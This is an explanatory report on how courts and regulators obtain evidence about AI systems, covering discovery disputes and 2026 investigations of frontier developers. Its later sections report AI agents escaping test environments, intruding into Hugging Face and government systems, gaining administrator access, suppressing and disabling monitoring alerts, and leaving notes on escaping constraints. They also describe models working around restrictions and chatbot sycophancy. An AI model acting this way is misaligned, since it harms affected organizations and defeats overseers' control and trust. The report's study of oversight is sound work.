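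Better information made some investigations much easier. New York's financial regulator examined complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. The bank that issued the card could identify the reasons, such as income or missed payments, for each disputed decision. The regulator then compared applicants statistically and found no unlawful discrimination. Mortgage applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union relied on research using loan data that lenders must publish by law, so they had evidence of racial disparities before they could demand any information from the company.

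Chien and colleagues recommend research that fits these conditions. Most academic tests for bias assume full access to the training data. Investigators need methods to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and logs, infer what the training data looked like from a partial sample, and test a system when they can see only its inputs and outputs. Research could also establish the minimum records an audit requires. A regulator could then demand that a company preserve these records, rather than discover years later that it had kept the wrong ones.

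They also want faster ways to search for alternative models. Under US discrimination law, a company can often defend a practice that harms a protected group by showing that the business needs it. That defence fails if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory practice that would serve the business as well. Many models can be similarly accurate on the same data, and some treat groups more equally than others. An agency that could search among them would know whether the disparity was avoidable, which the company may never have investigated.

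### A lending model in Massachusetts

State attorneys general have taken a larger role in these cases, particularly since President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to claims based on a practice's unequal effects. Morgan Lewis's *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) notes that state consumer-protection laws often allow a penalty for each violation and do not require proof that individuals lost money.

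In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used an AI model to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that the model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had trained its model on arbitrary human decisions, failed to test it for unequal effects and given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

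These findings are more specific than anything in the Kurbo or Cambridge Analytica complaints, in part because lending models are easier to examine. They usually have a limited list of named inputs, so an investigator can ask what each contributes and test the model without it. Meta's ad delivery system has no such list, so the Justice Department regulated its results instead. Under the settlement, Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, test them regularly for unfair effects and report to the attorney general on its compliance. Massachusetts should therefore learn what happens when Earnest changes its model, if the state has someone who can interpret the tests.

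## How far have courts opened AI systems to the opposing side?

Massachusetts could demand Earnest's records before filing any lawsuit. A private person who disputes an algorithm's decision usually has to sue first and then persuade a judge to order disclosure. These private disputes are also relevant to governments, because a regulator that sues a developer works under the same discovery rules and faces many of the same objections.

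In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied how courts handle requests for evidence about AI systems. They started with cases they knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations and searched with AI-assisted legal research tools. Few suits over modern AI have reached a final judgment, so they included older disputes about automated tools. They collected 13 cases or groups of cases, on subjects from DNA analysis and teacher ratings to chatbots. Judges settle many fights over evidence in minor orders that are hard to find, so the collection is good evidence of what companies argue but not of how often they win.

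### Objections to disclosure

Companies object on both grounds in Rule 26, relevance and cost. On relevance, a company may argue that a general description of its method is enough, or that its own studies already show that the system works. It may also argue that the system didn't make the decision. UnitedHealth, an insurer, took this position when patients sued over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital. It called the program a guide for physicians and asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program had replaced physicians in the cases of the patients named in the suit. The patients alleged that employees had to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and a physician's signature on a denial is little evidence of whether that was true. A magistrate judge refused UnitedHealth's request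 in 2025.

Companies object to giving access, citing trade secrets, their users' privacy and the work involved. The two sides also argue about what form access should take and whether the company should have kept records that no longer exist.

Cen and colleagues argue that these objections leave the person asking unable to justify access, because the facts she needs are inside the system. They call this the "privatization of proof": a private party can demand a justification for access while controlling the evidence needed to give one.

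In a lawsuit against State Farm, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's software subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. The court limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that it used nearly two dozen tools, but its lawyers objected when its witnesses were asked what the tools were for. No one answered whether State Farm had tested them for racial bias. State Farm then asked the court to decide, on this limited record, whether the homeowners could sue on behalf of other customers. The judge refused in June 2025 and let discovery continue.

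Cen and colleagues list seven things to which the parties have unequal access: models, data, documentation, logs of use, expertise, computing power, and infrastructure, meaning the software tools for running and testing models. Lawyers usually fight over the first four, but a plaintiff can do little with those without the other three. In a suit over Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud, the claimants found a qualified expert, but the judge barred him from testifying because they had not properly disclosed his report. A rejected job applicant also cannot afford to litigate on the scale of The New York Times, which has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

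### TrueAllele and FST

Cen and colleagues give an actual count only for TrueAllele, a program that compares a suspect's DNA with a sample containing DNA from several people. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that sample if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability if the suspect did not. Prosecutors use the result as evidence, and defendants have asked for the source code to check it. The researchers identified 24 proceedings in which the two sides disputed disclosure of the code, and courts refused to order it in 21.

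US courts apply different standards to scientific evidence. Judges applying the *Frye* standard ask whether scientists in the field generally accept the method. Judges applying *Daubert* also consider whether the method can be tested and how often it errs, which ought to favour disclosure. Courts refused disclosure in 12 of 13 *Frye* cases and in three of four *Daubert* cases. Cen and colleagues conclude that the standard makes little difference, but four *Daubert* cases are too few to tell.

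A California appeals court refused disclosure in *Chubbs* in 2015, reasoning that published articles, patents and the defence expert's own grasp of the method weakened her claim to need the code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure in *Pickett*, reasoning that a description of a method cannot show whether the code carries it out correctly. The program in that case was TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics. Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and all the studies the prosecution cited predated the version used in the case. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and with handwritten notes only. The defence would also have had to carry $3 million of insurance and accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. The court found that these terms made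 a meaningful review impossible.

An earlier case about a different program helped the defence in *Pickett*. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for the same kind of analysis, and in 2016 a federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered that its code be disclosed to the defence. A review of the code found that FST dropped some DNA locations that carried little information. This omission could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty than the full data did, and nobody could have learned of it from the documentation.

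This finding about FST showed that code review could find flaws that other checks missed, which defendants had been unable to prove without seeing code. It did not show that TrueAllele had a similar flaw. All three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code had heard arguments about errors in comparable software. A judge unsealed the FST code in 2017 at ProPublica's request, so later defendants could use what the first had found.

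### Searching OpenAI's training data

Judges have given plaintiffs more access in the copyright suits against AI developers, though slowly. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. To show copying, the plaintiffs wanted to find their articles in OpenAI's training data.

OpenAI set up two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on its own systems, and let the publishers' lawyers and experts search the data there instead of handing it over. The court called this arrangement "the sandbox". OpenAI kept control of the data, but the publishers had to write their own programs to search an enormous collection that only OpenAI's engineers knew well.

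The publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching when, on November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace where their articles appeared. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI attributes the loss to a settings change the Times had requested, and blames the Times for saving its work on a temporary drive. It maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times needed only to rerun its searches. The publishers could run those searches only on machines that OpenAI controlled.

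The publishers next asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements about individual works, which OpenAI called unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed on two kinds of search, one for web addresses belonging to the publishers and one for six-word sequences from their articles. Both searches would miss another website's paraphrase of an article. A six-word match can also be a coincidence, because common phrases such as "at the end of the day" can be that long.

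### The fight over ChatGPT logs

Only ChatGPT's output logs, not its training data, show what it writes for its users. In November 2024, almost a year after the Times sued, the publishers discovered that OpenAI had not been preserving these logs. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

The order covered conversations that users had already deleted, according to *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* in The Regulatory Review. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that it also covered temporary chats and API output for paying business customers, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June, but the parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save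 logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving logs linked to web domains that the publishers identified.

The publishers also sought ChatGPT logs, and by OpenAI's account, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million, which Wang ordered OpenAI on November 7, 2025, to produce. OpenAI argued that 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the case. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, Wang replied that the sample was a small part of the "tens of billions" of logs OpenAI held, and that it was relevant to damages and fair use (the rule that allows some copying without permission) as well as to copying. OpenAI would remove identifying details, and only the lawyers and others approved under the protective order could see the conversations.

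OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected this and refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026 (Currier, 2026). Wang had relied on the example of Anthropic, a competitor that had been willing to produce five million conversations in another case.

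Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Later logs show the combined behavior of the model and the filter, so only the older ones can show how much the filter was blocking.

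### What the logs have shown so far

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations. It added that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

That is about one in every 830,000 conversations. Such copying is clearly rare, but OpenAI holds a very large number of conversations. If the sample is typical, 20 billion of them would contain about 24,000 instances. The figure leaves out close paraphrases, which could replace a newspaper article just as well for many readers.

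The publishers dispute whether they received usable data. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), The New York Times accuses OpenAI of redacting the 20 million logs so heavily that they were "unusable". If OpenAI's process for removing personal details also removed names from quoted articles, it could have broken up passages that would otherwise have matched the originals.

In the same motion, the publishers make the more serious allegation that OpenAI hid for two years that it could search its training data and logs for their articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes their claim that this emerged only when the court made an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, testify a second time. If they are right, the months of searching in the sandbox were partly unnecessary. The public cannot judge the allegation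 because, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), court documents omit most of the testimony.

In March 2026 OpenAI made a demand of its own, asking for the prompts the Times had used to produce an exhibit of copied articles, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The request was reasonable because the prompts show how much effort it took to get that output from the model. OpenAI also says that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October after the company showed that their lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this. Courts therefore have reason to check plaintiffs' technical evidence as well as developers'.

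By early November 2026, Stein had still not decided whether the training was fair use. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works. After nearly three years of litigation, the public had some summary figures and many redacted filings, but only the lawyers and their experts had access to the conversations.

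### What Meta had not searched

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of pirated books to train Meta's Llama models. Meta withheld the overall composition of its training data. The judge did order it to produce data used to train Llama's responses about intellectual property, but not the raw material behind that data. The court found that the raw material would be too burdensome to produce, relying on Meta's own technical paper, which described it as "massive". Meta wrote that passage to explain why it used fewer, better examples, not to estimate the burden of copying files for a lawsuit.

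Meta's account of its records was also incomplete. A company witness testified that Meta could find no further details of what it had downloaded from Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books, but in April 2025 the company produced logs of those downloads from a former employee's files. The authors found two internal databases only because a document linked to them. By their account, the databases showed that Meta had approved taking data from sites that the US government lists as notorious piracy markets, and that its policy team had advised against it. In November 2025 the court ordered further searches.

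Much of this came too late for the main decision. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled that Meta's training was fair use, partly because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their books. He suggested that plaintiffs with better evidence of harm would probably win. Cen and colleagues connect this outcome to the missing training records, but the connection is loose, because a list of the books in the data would not show whether Llama reduces their sales. The download logs matter more to a separate claim that Meta distributed pirated copies, which was still pending in March 2026.

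### Deaths linked to chatbots

Families who sue over a death can often read the chatbot conversations on the user's phone or account, while the publishers had to fight for access to conversations. Adam Raine's parents, for example, found months of his conversations with ChatGPT after his death and sued OpenAI in August 2025. Such records show what the chatbot wrote, but a family still needs discovery to learn how the company tested the model or what its safety systems detected at the time.

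Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, before a jury trial that might have made their technical records public.

A case against TikTok shows how long a family can wait even for discovery to begin. Tawainna Anderson sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended. A judge dismissed the suit in 2022 under Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. An appeals court revived it in August 2024, reasoning that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. When Cen and colleagues described the case in 2026, discovery had not begun and no court had examined how the recommendation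 system worked, although both decisions depended on how to classify it.

### Replacing one form of access with another

Many of these disputes are about access to specific material, such as the source code or the training data. Cen and colleagues think that courts should ask what the party needs to prove, because it can often prove the same thing with different kinds of access. An expert who cannot inspect a model's internals might learn enough by sending it many queries, if the expert has the logs and enough computing power to test it systematically. The company can then protect what it considers most sensitive.

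Suppose a publisher wants to show that a model copied an article, and the developer replies that the model merely predicted likely sentences. The publisher could query models of similar size from before and after the article appeared. If only the newer models reproduce it, prediction is a poor explanation. The publisher would not need to see the training data for this test, but the developer would need to have kept the older models in working order. If it had not, searching the training data for six-word sequences from the article might work instead.

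They propose a three-part test for deciding such disputes. The fight over the 20 million ChatGPT logs shows how it would work.

A judge moves past the first step of the test only if the publishers could not prove their claim with what they already have, but could prove it with everything OpenAI has. The publishers had their articles and some copied passages obtained with their own prompts. This evidence could not show what ordinary users receive, but OpenAI's logs could.

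The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the publishers reproduce the basis of their claim. For copyright, Cen and colleagues suggest that this is the ability to query the relevant models. The request passes if

*B*<sub>request</sub> / *R*<sub>request</sub> ≥ *B*<sub>baseline</sub> / *R*<sub>baseline</sub>

where *B* is the benefit to the party asking and *R* is the risk to the company. Take some invented numbers. If queries have a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, the baseline ratio is 5. A sample of 20 million logs without names might have a benefit of 30 and a risk of 5, which gives 6, so it passes. All 1.4 billion conversations might have a benefit of 40 but a risk of 40, which gives 1, so that request fails.

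Finally, the company may offer a substitute that serves the same purpose and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over what it found. That might have revealed copied passages, but the publishers also needed the other conversations to see whether people were using ChatGPT in place of a newspaper, and they would have had to trust OpenAI's search. The offer therefore fails this test, and Wang reached the same result under the existing rules.

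The second step is the weakest. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what it would cost the party to obtain equivalent access elsewhere. Training a copy of a model is so expensive that, by this measure, its internals are extremely valuable even if they would prove almost nothing in the case. Yet Cen and colleagues expect requests for model internals to fail, partly for lack of benefit. A ratio can also reject a request that is well worth granting. With the same baseline of 5, a request with a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10 would fail, although it would give the publisher four times the benefit of the queries.

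The first step brings back some of the circularity that the test is supposed to remove, because the judge must decide whether hidden evidence would prove the claim before anyone outside the company has seen it. The test is more useful to a judge as a list of questions than as a calculation. One of its better features is that it counts secrecy as part of the risk, so secrecy alone cannot defeat a request.

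### Where substitution fails

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected each time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. To test this, he needs to know who applied, what scores they received and who advanced.

Workday agreed to produce the data used to train one of its models to represent skills. It also suggested that Mobley buy job applicant data from other companies. Neither dataset can show how the software treated the people who applied. Sending test applications to the software would help more, but Workday adapts it to each employer, so an expert would need the settings each employer used at the time.

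Workday said the records of real applicants belonged to its customers. The customers sent Mobley's lawyers back to Workday, which had the records on its servers. Workday said it had no data on whether its skills-matching tool was biased, because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, although Workday's fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. The company also claimed legal privilege over its internal audits, and said it no longer had access to the data used in one of them. If courts accept such answers, a company can be better off not testing its system, or letting only its lawyers test it.

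Access to source code does not replace access to data. Teachers in Houston challenged a program that the school district used to rate them by their students' progress. The teachers' expert read some of the code under a protective order but could not reproduce the scores. The program calculated all the teachers' scores together, so checking one teacher's score required the data on all the others.

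Queries to a current model also cannot show how a retired version behaved, and the retired version's logs cover only what people happened to ask it. No number of queries to Llama could have revealed what Meta's policy team advised.

### When a government asks

A government agency can avoid much of the circular problem because *Morton Salt* lets it demand records before it has evidence of a violation. It can also send demands to both a software company and the company's customers, which would make it harder for each to refer investigators to the other.

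Governments can also examine a whole population of cases. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS that issued fraud findings without human review. The state's Auditor General reviewed more than 22,000 findings and determined that 93 percent involved no fraud, and a federal appeals court later relied on that figure. No claimant could have produced it alone, because a person accused by the program could see little beyond her own case. However, the audit came only after the program had stopped issuing findings without human review.

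Courts and agencies cannot obtain records that nobody made. Plaintiffs who challenged Idaho's program for setting disability budgets obtained its data and formulas through the court, but there were no accuracy tests to obtain because the state had never run any. An agency usually could not obtain a privileged audit either. Agencies also need engineers and computers to use what they receive, and they may prefer not to challenge a developer. In the Times case, the Trump administration took OpenAI's side, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026).

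Governments have also been the ones asked to open their systems. Michigan's agency proposed to produce its records by opening them one screen at a time, printing each page and scanning it. Canada's immigration department deleted the spreadsheets its officers used to review visa applications every day. The Houston school district could not have checked its teachers' scores, because the software company, SAS, refused to show it the code. A public body that buys such a system can write access to its code, logs and old versions into the contract, while the seller still wants the sale.

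## What have investigations of frontier AI developers obtained?

A government can start an investigation by demanding the kind of records that the newspapers spent years arguing over. During 2026, state and federal authorities demanded such records from OpenAI several times, and the FTC also demanded them from Anthropic. Only California has described in any detail what it received. It did so while suing OpenAI, so most of what outsiders know about what these demands produced comes from one side of a dispute.

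### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. California's lawyers call this kind of event a loss-of-control incident because the agents acted outside the limits their developer had set.

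According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Ignoring the signs would mean that someone saw a warning and did nothing, while missing them could mean that OpenAI's monitoring never produced a warning. Alert records and engineers' messages would show which happened, but the complaint's wording suggests that California did not have them when it sued.

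### California's two investigations

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had previously investigated OpenAI over its plan to restructure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the plan raised the question of what would happen to its charitable assets. The investigation took about a year and a half and ended in October 2025 with concessions, including a commitment to prioritize safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also reviewed the plan.

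OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, since it would have struggled to complete the restructuring if the two states had opposed it. Volkswagen was in a similar position when CARB withheld its certificate. But the restructuring review was mainly about who would control OpenAI and what would happen to its charitable assets. A year later, California was using subpoenas to find out what had happened in OpenAI's tests, so the review does not seem to have given the state a way to follow them.

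The California Attorney General's office opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, the office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports that the office wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed. California sued on November 16, about seven weeks after announcing the subpoena.

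In its most specific claim about what it learned, the state alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, what happened in July was not an isolated event. But the figure is hard to interpret because the state doesn't give a time period, a definition of losing control or the total number of tests. Eighty incidents would be a high failure rate in a thousand tests but a low one in ten million, although even a single failure can do great damage. An agent that opened a forbidden web page might also count the same as one that broke into a government database.

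California also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorized access to databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases containing health information. It further alleges that groups of agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. California says OpenAI and third parties identified such attacks after July, so the state may have learned of many of them without using its subpoenas.

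The state says that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. These communications may show when the company warned an affected organization, but they are unlikely to show what OpenAI's engineers told each other or what its monitoring recorded.

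OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It said that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

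Both accounts could be largely true. A company can publish a long report and still withhold the records behind it. Seven weeks is also a short time to negotiate the scope of a broad subpoena, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was stalling or California sued before ordinary negotiations had finished.

The lawsuit lets California seek evidence from OpenAI through discovery. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large. California may learn more through the nuisance claim, because it has to show how dangerous the testing is. The number and severity of all the incidents should therefore be relevant, whereas the deception claim calls for records that bear on particular promises. The case is also in state court, where discovery can cover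 anything relevant to the subject matter of the case, a somewhat broader standard than the federal one.

### Alabama's 16 requests

Alabama and 14 other states had already sent OpenAI a letter in early August, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). According to Alabama Daily News, they asked OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion, including emails and internal reviews, and to stop similar tests until it could prove they were safe. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

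The text of that subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), is public. It demands the names of everyone at OpenAI involved in the July intrusion or the testing that led to it, along with all documents on either subject. It also requires OpenAI to describe in writing the safety measures it had in place, and to produce records of the harm the intrusion caused and of other unauthorized intrusions by its models.

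One request asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and another asks for the related documents. These requests are well chosen because an engineer's warning is some of the best evidence of what a company knew.

Many of Alabama's questions came from published sources. The state defines the July intrusion by reference to OpenAI's blog post and a technical timeline from Hugging Face, and three of its 16 requests quote or cite the blog post. Another request quotes a Reuters report that a model had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself", some with instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. Without that report, Alabama would probably not have known to ask about the notes.

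Some requests are so broad that it is hard to imagine OpenAI complying in full. Read literally, "all materials" relating to the unreleased model would include its training data, its code and the model itself. Lawyers draft requests this broadly to avoid leaving anything out, but the breadth almost guarantees a negotiation, in which OpenAI would have the advantage of knowing what the records contain.

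The format is also a problem. By default, Alabama asks for documents as images of letter-size pages, with the text in separate files. That works for emails, but an agent can take thousands of actions in a single run (one attempt at a task from start to finish), and an investigator needs to search and sort them by computer.

One of Alabama's 16 requests to OpenAI covers all materials on evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking, which would include tests where nothing went wrong. Alabama did not ask for a sample of these materials, and none of the 16 requests is for the number of tests OpenAI ran. What OpenAI has produced in response is not publicly known.

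### Investigations of ChatGPT

A larger group of states was already investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the company received their subpoena on June 12, 2026. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports 42 states, while Fortune (2026) refers only to "several". According to eWeek, the same coalition had sent a warning letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI in December 2025.

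According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026), the subpoena covered advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, company policies, "deep learning models" and "model sycophancy". Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. It is a promising subject for investigators because it involves both how the chatbot was designed and what the company knew. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, so the company should have records of how it tested the update and why it released it.

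"Deep learning models" is a much vaguer category. It could mean a list of products, a technical description or the models themselves, so the states would have to specify which they wanted. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", but nobody has reported what it handed over.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI that same month. Its prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General. These conversations gave investigators a model's raw output, which California says OpenAI's responses did not include for the agents. But one person's conversations cannot show how often ChatGPT gives other users similar answers.

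On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separate suits in their own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people, such as parental controls and break reminders, and would keep improving them.

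With eight suits, the states have eight chances to persuade a judge to order disclosure, and a request that fails in Idaho might succeed in Kansas. Each suit also brings its own negotiations with the company. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The demand for a pause could give Arkansas grounds to seek records of OpenAI's internal tests, a request that would otherwise be hard to justify in a case about a consumer chatbot.

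The suits were too recent by early December to have produced much, and they may never produce a public record. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, and OpenAI might also prefer to settle before a trial.

### The FTC and METR

Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's investigation also began before the Hugging Face incident. An FTC official confirmed to them on September 30 that the agency was looking at OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

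An evaluator's files are valuable because the developer did not write them. METR could have records of which version of a model it was allowed to test, how long it had and what it reported back. If a developer later claimed that nobody could have foreseen a model's behavior, those records might support or contradict it. METR also sees more than one company's practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. An investigator who read only OpenAI's files could not tell whether its monitoring was unusually weak. But METR depends on developers for access, and they may be less willing to grant it if the FTC can obtain its files.

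The FTC has confirmed its October 14 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, but what is publicly known about their contents comes from one unnamed source in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. METR seems an obvious candidate for the later demands to outside organizations, though the FTC has not publicly confirmed sending it one.

An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Executives can explain what the company promised and why it released a model, but the engineers who ran the tests are more likely to know what the monitoring recorded and how the agents got out.

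The FTC has declined to comment further on the investigation, CBS News reported. It normally keeps companies' submissions confidential unless it brings a case, so the lack of public findings is little indication of how much it has received. Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi.

### What the developers published

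OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face incident a month before Alabama issued its subpoena. By November it had added the two reports mentioned in its reply to California. According to Boone, it also reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California cited both disclosures in its lawsuit.

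The report about suppressed alerts is especially useful to a regulator because, unlike a count of 80 incidents, it shows that an agent with no alerts may still have misbehaved. An investigator who had not read it might ask for every alert and assume that an agent with none had behaved well.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

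A demand for existing documents might not have produced this explanation, because someone had to study the models' behavior to work out why they had continued. Anthropic's staff had the logs, models and expertise needed to do this, while a state attorney general's office would have had to get all three from others.

In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Curi reports that the Trump administration called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately.

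So far, the public has learned more about how agents fail from these publications than from any known response to a subpoena. But some of them were not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face already knew about the July intrusion and could have disclosed it, and OpenAI published its later reports while several governments were investigating. Nobody can say how much either company would have published if it hadn't expected questions.

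The companies also chose which incidents to describe and in how much detail. A careful account of four incidents can be informative without showing how many occurred in total. California's complaint that OpenAI withheld the "full universe" of incidents is about this missing information. A subpoena can obtain it only if investigators ask for records that the company does not select.

### What 3,000 clean runs would show

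Random sampling would remove the company's choice. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all agent runs contain an incident, and an investigator selects *n* runs at random. Each run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If incidents were common, a completely clean sample would be very lucky. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

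(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an investigator examined 3,000 randomly chosen runs and found no incidents, the bound would be 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If one run contained an incident, the bound would rise to about 0.16 percent.

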